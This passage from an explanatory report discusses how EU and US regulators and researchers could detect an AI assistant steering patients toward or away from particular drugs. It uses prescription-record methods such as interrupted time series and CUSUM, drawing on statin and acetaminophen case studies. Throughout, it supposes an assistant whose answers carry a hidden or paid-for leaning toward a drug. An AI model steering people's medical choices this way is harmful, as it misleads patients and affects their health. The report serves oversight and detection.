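The European Commission has the broadest powers over the models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can require documents and other information needed to check compliance, and it can evaluate a model through a programming interface or the source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

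The Act does not mention shifts in medical treatment. Its most relevant duty requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale. This could cover an assistant that moved many patients onto a dangerous drug. The duty would be hard to apply to a two-point shift between acceptable treatments, because the Commission would have to show a significant negative effect and link it to the model's advanced capabilities.

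The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks that providers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Steering that someone secretly paid for might count as harmful manipulation, but a leaning picked up from training text probably would not. The duty to report serious incidents is also not well suited to this problem. It covers events such as deaths and serious injuries, and when a small shift is spread across a population, no patient may be able to show that the assistant caused the harm.

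The Commission could therefore probably obtain an analysis of health answers if it already suspected a systemic risk. It would find it harder to require every provider to keep a holdout group as a routine precaution, because the Act does not explicitly require one and the Commission can order new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better fit in one respect, because it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their effects on public health and to give approved researchers data for studying such risks. Google Search is one of these services, so researchers could ask for data about the AI summaries above its results. A standalone assistant would have the same duties only if the European Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

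In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could send similar orders about assistants' medical answers, which might reveal what the companies already measure. The Food and Drug Administration's authority over software depends largely on whether the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and developers of general-purpose assistants usually say their products are not intended for those purposes.

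A California law passed in 2025 requires developers to publish the release date of each new or substantially modified frontier model. This would help researchers date major updates, but a small change that altered which antidepressant an assistant recommended might not count as substantial.

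## Looking for the shift in prescription records

Testing an assistant's answers can show that its advice has changed, but not whether patients then received different drugs. Researchers need prescription records to find that out. They have already used such records to measure the effects of two public messages about medicines: an Australian television programme in 2013 and a White House briefing in 2025. Both had a known date and a huge audience. An assistant's leaning would be harder to find because it may have no clear start and a much smaller effect.

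### A television programme about statins

On 24 and 31 October 2013, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation aired a two-part science programme that questioned the link between cholesterol and heart disease. It also suggested that statins did less good and more harm than patients had heard. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each part.

In *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) cite their 2015 study of what happened next. The study used pharmacy records from July 2009 to June 2014 for a random sample of Australians with subsidised prescriptions, including 191,833 who had received a statin. They were mostly older or on low incomes, with an average age of 72.

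Statin dispensing fell by 2.6% in the week of the first broadcast (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 3.8%). It was still at the lower level eight months later, when the data ended. Across Australia, this would mean about 14,000 fewer prescriptions a week, with roughly 61,000 people affected. Dispensing of stomach-acid drugs, which many of the same patients take, did not change, so a general fall in pharmacy visits is unlikely to explain the drop.

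The number of people who stopped taking statins rose by 29% in the first week, then returned to normal over 18 weeks. A temporary rise in stopping can cause a lasting fall in use if most people who stop do not start again. However, the researchers estimated that only about 29,000 additional people stopped, so the rest of the fall must have come from fewer people starting statins and patients taking them less regularly.

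British newspapers and broadcasters covered a similar controversy over statins from October 2013 to March 2014. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) found that people already taking statins were temporarily more likely to stop, but found no evidence that the coverage deterred newly eligible patients from starting. A leaning against a drug might also show up first among people who already take it.

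### How an interrupted time series works

The Australian, British and White House studies all used an interrupted time series. Researchers estimate the trend before an event, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. In its simplest form, the model is:

prescriptions = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event + error

The variable "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in slope. Suppose prescriptions were rising by 200 a month and had reached 100,000 when the event happened. The trend predicts 101,200 six months later. If pharmacies dispensed 98,200, the estimated effect is a loss of 3,000 prescriptions, or about 3%.

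Schaffer and colleagues describe three basic shapes for an effect. A step is a sudden change that lasts, like the fall in Australian statin dispensing. A pulse is a temporary change, like the rise in people stopping statins. A ramp is a change that grows over time. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, advise researchers to choose the shape before looking at the results. Otherwise they may try several and settle on one that fits random fluctuations.

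The model also has to allow for seasonal patterns. Australians fill the most prescriptions in November and December, because many have by then passed an annual spending limit that lowers their charges until the new year. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the October broadcast could therefore have made it look as if the programme increased statin use.

Neighbouring months also tend to have similar figures, so 12 months of data contain less information than 12 independent measurements. The Australian study accounted for this by predicting each week's figure from earlier ones. No statistical adjustment can account for an unrelated event that happens at the same time, so a comparison drug is very useful.

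### The White House briefing on acetaminophen and leucovorin

On 22 September 2025, President Trump and senior health officials warned that taking acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol, known outside the United States as paracetamol) during pregnancy was linked to autism. They also promoted leucovorin, a form of folate used alongside some cancer treatments, as a treatment for autism. The evidence for both claims was weak.

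Psychiatric News' *Trump Spoke About Autism; Doctors Apparently Listened* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study by Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett of prescribing after the White House autism briefing. They used Cosmos, a database of medical records from nearly 40,000 American hospitals and clinics, to study the period from 30 June to 7 December 2025. The table combines that account with figures from Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) and HealthDay (2026).

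| | Acetaminophen orders for pregnant women in emergency departments | New leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| First month, compared with the trend | −16% | +93% |
| All 11 weeks after the briefing | −10% | +71% |
| Change in the rate | 22.5 fewer per 1,000 visits | 17.5 more per 100,000 visits |
| Comparisons that did not change | Acetaminophen for other women; opioids and intravenous fluid for pregnant women | Folic acid |

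In the database, these percentages come to only about 2,000 missing orders across 88,857 visits by pregnant women and about 1,500 extra prescriptions across 8.6 million visits by children.

The fall in acetaminophen orders was largest in the third week, at 20%. Judging by the averages in the table, it shrank to about 6% or 7% after the first month. The message's effect may have faded, or the usual rise in acetaminophen use in late autumn may have partly hidden it. Epocrates points out that the model did not adjust for this rise, which could not have been detected from twelve weeks of summer data. The lack of a clear change among other women is some evidence against a large seasonal effect.

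Leucovorin shows how much the choice of baseline matters. According to UC San Diego's *Leucovorin Prescriptions for Children with Autism Surged After Public Attention* (2026), the rate among children with autism held at about 34 prescriptions per 100,000 visits for two years. It began to climb in early 2025, around the time of a national television report about a child whose speech had improved on the drug. The rate had reached 335 by August, before the White House said anything about the drug, and it passed 835 in November.

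Another study, described in CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* (2026), reported that prescribing to children aged 10 and under was 1,348% higher after the briefing than in February, a figure that includes the effect of the television report. Faust and Barnett compared prescribing with the trend in the weeks just before the briefing, so their 71% is the better estimate of what the briefing added, although it depends on how fast prescribing would have grown without the briefing.

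None of these records show whether patients asked for the change or doctors decided on it. Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether the pregnant women took another painkiller or went without.

### Why a leaning would be harder to see

Faust and Barnett knew exactly when the briefing took place, but a leaning may have no clear start date. It might arrive with an update that the developer releases over several weeks, or it might have been in the assistant from the start. Researchers could test every possible start date, but with 60 months of data they would find some apparent breaks by chance.

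The effect could also grow slowly even if the assistant's answers never changed. Monthly use of AI for health information nearly doubled among American adults between June 2024 and May 2026. If assistants had a constant leaning toward a drug, demand for it would have risen gradually as more patients consulted them. In an interrupted time series analysis, much of that rise would be counted as part of the existing trend.

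A popular assistant reaches every region at about the same time, so there may be no unaffected population to compare against. But regions and age groups differ in how much they use it, so researchers can still make a weaker comparison between them.

### A million prescriptions a month

Suppose doctors write a million prescriptions for a drug each month. If each is an independent event, the monthly total has a standard deviation of 1,000 (the square root of a million), or 0.1%. A shift of 1% is 10,000 prescriptions, or ten standard deviations, so chance alone would almost never produce it.

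Ordinary events can move the total by more. A month with 22 working days has about 5% more surgery time than one with 21. Winter infections, shortages, price changes and new guidelines can also move it. Long-term trends can be steep. *Trends in Statin Use in Seniors 1999 to 2013* (Minard, Corkum and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of people in a Canadian drug programme for older residents who received a statin rose from 5.3% to 20.7% in 14 years, an average increase of 0.8% a month.

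Researchers can adjust for much of this. Suppose the monthly total still varies by 1% after adjustment, and researchers have 24 months of data from before a change. The table shows the smallest step they would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column assumes that the remaining variation has a correlation of 0.8 with that of a similar drug.

| Months of data after the change | One drug alone | Compared with a similar drug |
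|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the months are independent and the underlying trend is known exactly. They also show that frequent updates make a shift harder to detect. If the developer replaces a version after two months, only a large effect would be visible.

The middle case in the worked estimate was 9,000 extra prescriptions in 10 million visits. If half of those visits would have ended in a prescription for the drug anyway, the extra prescriptions amount to a rise of only 0.18%, well below anything in the table. Only a leaning with an unusually strong effect would therefore be detectable in national totals.

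Counting first prescriptions separately would make the shift easier to detect. If a tenth of prescriptions go to new patients, and all the extra prescriptions do too, a 0.18% rise in the total is initially a 1.8% rise in first prescriptions. First prescriptions may vary more from month to month, but few other simple changes would make the signal ten times as large. Researchers could also look at younger patients, who use assistants more, or at a brand's share of prescriptions in its drug class.

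### Why side-effect reports would miss it

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and companies. These reports can reveal a rare reaction that trials were too small to find, but they are poorly suited to detecting a shift in demand. If a patient with a borderline need for a statin takes one, the prescription is ordinary and there is nothing to report.

Suppose a leaning adds 10,000 prescriptions for a drug that causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, and one case in ten is reported. The regulator would receive one extra report, probably of a known side effect, and would have no reason to connect it with an assistant.

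Publicity can also influence what people report. *A Noisy Signal?* examined 1,776 reports to the FDA that linked autism to paracetamol alone. Consumers submitted 98.6% of them, compared with 71.9% of all reports involving autism. Such reports might rise only because more people have heard the claim.

The gap is even wider for a leaning against a drug. If a patient stops a statin and later has a heart attack, nobody will report the heart attack as a side effect of the statin.

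### What existing systems can do

The FDA's Sentinel system is the main American system for studying the safety of medicines after approval. It uses insurance claims and other health records, and covers at least 100 million people, according to a federal contract notice on HigherGov. Minutes of a meeting between the FDA and drug companies record 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 labelling changes and the withdrawal of one drug.

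Sentinel is mostly used to answer specific questions about a drug's safety, but it can also track how many people use a drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *PDUFA VII Sentinel System Report* lists trends in drug use among the system's contributions. The FDA could therefore query Sentinel to see whether use of a particular antidepressant rose after a certain date. Claims data do not normally show what patients bought over the counter or whether they had consulted an AI assistant. The FDA says that when Sentinel cannot answer a safety question, the reason is usually a limitation of claims data or a gap in methods.

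Medicare's claims cover millions of older Americans and identify the prescriber, which let Li and Zhou trace the effect of Practice Fusion's alerts. But older people are the least likely to use assistants, and Medicare's public files on prescribers come out more than a year late. Companies such as IQVIA sell much more recent counts of prescriptions filled at retail pharmacies. These cover people of all ages, including some who pay cash, but they are expensive and usually lack the patient's diagnosis.

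Cosmos may be the most useful American source for this purpose. It records diagnoses as well as prescriptions, so researchers could, for instance, look only at patients with mild depression. It is also quick enough that Faust and Barnett published their results less than three months after their data ended.

England publishes the most detailed open data. Since 2011, the National Health Service has released monthly prescribing figures for every general practice, down to the brand and dose, according to *Identifying Patterns of Clinical Interest in Clinicians’ Treatment Preferences*. OpenPrescribing, a free website run by researchers at Oxford, turns these figures into charts and more than 80 standard measures. The figures come out about seven weeks after the month ends. For example, PrescQIPP's *Reporting timescales* (2026) listed the July figures as due on 20 September.

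OpenPrescribing also sends practices alerts when their prescribing changes. Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, explain the method, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). It adds up small deviations from a practice's usual level until they are too large to be noise:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's value − usual value − allowance)

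The allowance is half a standard deviation, and the alert comes when the sum reaches five standard deviations. If a practice's figure rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about half a standard deviation a month, so an alert would take about ten months. A second sum tracks decreases.

This system would miss a leaning that affected every practice equally, because it tracks each practice's percentile, or rank among all practices. If every practice prescribed 1% more of a drug, the ranks would stay the same and the system would send no alert.

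Applying CUSUM to the difference between the national total and its forecast would solve this problem. If the usual monthly variation were 1%, a lasting shift of 1% would again take about ten months to trigger an alert, and a shift of 0.5% would take about three years. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, each drug would produce a false alarm about once every 39 years, so monitoring 500 drugs would produce roughly one a month. OpenPrescribing (2026) was rebuilding its software and recruiting advisers on new measures this spring, so this may be a good time to suggest one.

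Other methods can estimate when a change happened without a date specified in advance. Walker, Pretis and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in responsiveness to warranted behaviour change among NHS clinicians*, used indicator saturation, which tests for a break at every point in a practice's record. After a contraceptive's patent expired, the typical practice took eight months to start switching to the cheaper version. It took 18 months to start responding to new guidance on antibiotics for urinary infections. Even a well-publicised change can therefore appear gradual in national data. The typical changes were 38% and 66%, so the study is little evidence that the method could detect a shift of 1%.

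### Designs that could attribute a shift

A change in prescribing could have causes other than the assistant. The most convincing test would be a staggered release, in which a developer gives an update to a random half of American states three months before the rest. Seasons, national news and guidelines would affect both halves alike, so researchers could compare ordinary prescription records without knowing who had used the assistant. Developers usually stagger releases by account, which leaves users of both versions in every state. Staggering by account works for a holdout group whose members link their medical records, but not for regional data.

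Outages are of limited use as experiments. One that lasts an afternoon would have little effect, because most patients could wait or open a different assistant. A long one could be informative. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, though far fewer people were using it for health questions then. Studying an outage also means comparing an assistant with no assistant, so, like the Sichuan trial, it cannot isolate the effect of a leaning.

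Researchers could also compare regions where many people use assistants with regions where few do, much as Alpert and colleagues compared places with more and fewer older residents. If an update to an assistant raises prescribing among its users by one percentage point, overall prescribing rises by 0.3 points where 30% of patients use it and by 0.1 points where 10% do. The study would have to detect a difference of only 0.2 points between regions that also differ in age, income and access to doctors. Comparing each region with its own past removes the permanent differences, but not the effects of other changes that happen at the same time as the update.

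Comparing the favoured drug with a close substitute removes the effects of many shared influences, such as seasonal illness and the number of doctor visits. But if the assistant moves patients from the substitute to the favoured drug, the substitute loses what the favoured drug gains, and the difference in their prescriptions overstates the gain. If the assistant favours both drugs, their gains may cancel out and hide the leaning. A second comparison with an unrelated drug, like the stomach-acid drugs in the Australian study, would help with both problems.

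Demand for substitutes can also change for other reasons. Searches for ibuprofen rose after the White House briefing, perhaps because people were looking for an alternative to acetaminophen. Prescriptions for two antipsychotics used in autism rose slightly in late 2025, possibly because leucovorin was in short supply.

The most direct approach is to ask patients. Clinics could add a question to the check-in form asking whether the patient has consulted an assistant about this problem, and which one. Phreesia's *Your patients are asking AI about their symptoms* suggests that waiting for patients to mention it would miss nearly half of them. Some clinicians may soon ask anyway. KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* reports that a piece in *JAMA Psychiatry* calls for mental health professionals to ask routinely about AI use.

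People who use assistants differ from those who don't, so researchers should compare how prescribing changes in each group. Suppose that after an update to the assistant, prescribing rises from 40% to 42% among users and from 38% to 38.5% among everyone else. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 1.5 points. If a fifth of patients were users, detecting that effect would take about 105,000 visits before the update and as many after it, which a large hospital network could collect. The estimate could still be wrong if the update coincided with a change in who used the assistant.

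### From a change in answers to a test of the records

Searching prescription records alone would produce many false alarms. Testing 500 drugs for a break in each of 60 months would produce about 1,500 results that are significant at the 5% level by chance. An audit of the assistant's answers can narrow the search to one drug and one date.

Suppose an update on 1 March raises the share of answers about mild depression that recommend a certain antidepressant from 50% to 55%. The investigation could then go as follows:

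1. The auditors repeat the test with fresh questions to confirm the change, and check that it also appears in the consumer product.
2. Before opening the records, researchers publish a prediction. It names the drug, the direction, the patients most likely to be affected, the comparison drugs and the period in which the effect should appear.
3. They estimate the effect on first prescriptions from March onwards, using at least two years of earlier data.
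4. They look for other explanations, such as a shortage, a price cut, a new guideline or an advertising campaign.
5. They check whether the change is larger where more patients use the assistant.
6. If the developer reverses the update, they test whether prescribing moves back.

The prediction should include the size of the shift, which is about nine extra prescriptions per 10,000 visits in the middle case of the worked estimate. If prescriptions for the antidepressant jumped by 10% instead, the assistant would be an unlikely cause, and the researchers should look harder for another one. Finding no visible effect would not rule out an influence from the assistant, because the expected change might be too small to detect.

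Auditors can also start from the prescription records. If CUSUM flags an unexplained rise in a drug's use, they can search the assistant's stored answers for a change in the preceding months. They should treat any match with caution, because assistants are updated so often that nearly any rise will come soon after an update. A long-standing leaning could also cause a rise without any change in the answers, if more patients have begun to use the assistant.

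### When to raise an alarm and who could act

A confirmed change in the assistant's answers should be enough to start an investigation, but not to claim that demand has shifted. Investigators should claim a shift only if prescribing moved in the predicted direction, during the predicted period, and by more than it did for the comparison drugs, with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. A larger effect among heavier users of the assistant would make the case much stronger. The same standard should apply to increases and decreases.

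Dangerous advice justifies acting on less evidence. If an update made an assistant more likely to recommend opioids, or to tell people to stop taking insulin, the change in its answers would be reason enough to act, and waiting a year for prescription data would be irresponsible.

In other cases, doctors would need to judge whether the shift was harmful. After the Australian programme, statin dispensing fell by 6.0% among people who took no other heart or diabetes medicines, some of whom may have had little to gain from a statin. It fell by 1.9% among people with diabetes, many of whom had a clear reason to take one. An alarm based only on total dispensing would not have shown this difference.

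The developer could act fastest, by reversing the update or correcting the assistant's answers. Regulators could ask the developer for records of what changed, and the FDA could warn doctors and patients about a particular drug. Health services and insurers could alert the practices where prescribing had changed most, and doctors could ask patients what an assistant had told them.

Public corrections may not be enough. The FDA's written announcement corrected several of the White House's claims but received much less attention than the briefing, as Barnett and Faust wrote in a commentary quoted by CIDRAP. The Australian broadcaster withdrew its programme for breaching impartiality standards, but many viewers had already stopped taking their statins. A developer is in a better position because it could notify the users who had asked about the drug, though it would need to reach them before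 they threw away their pills.
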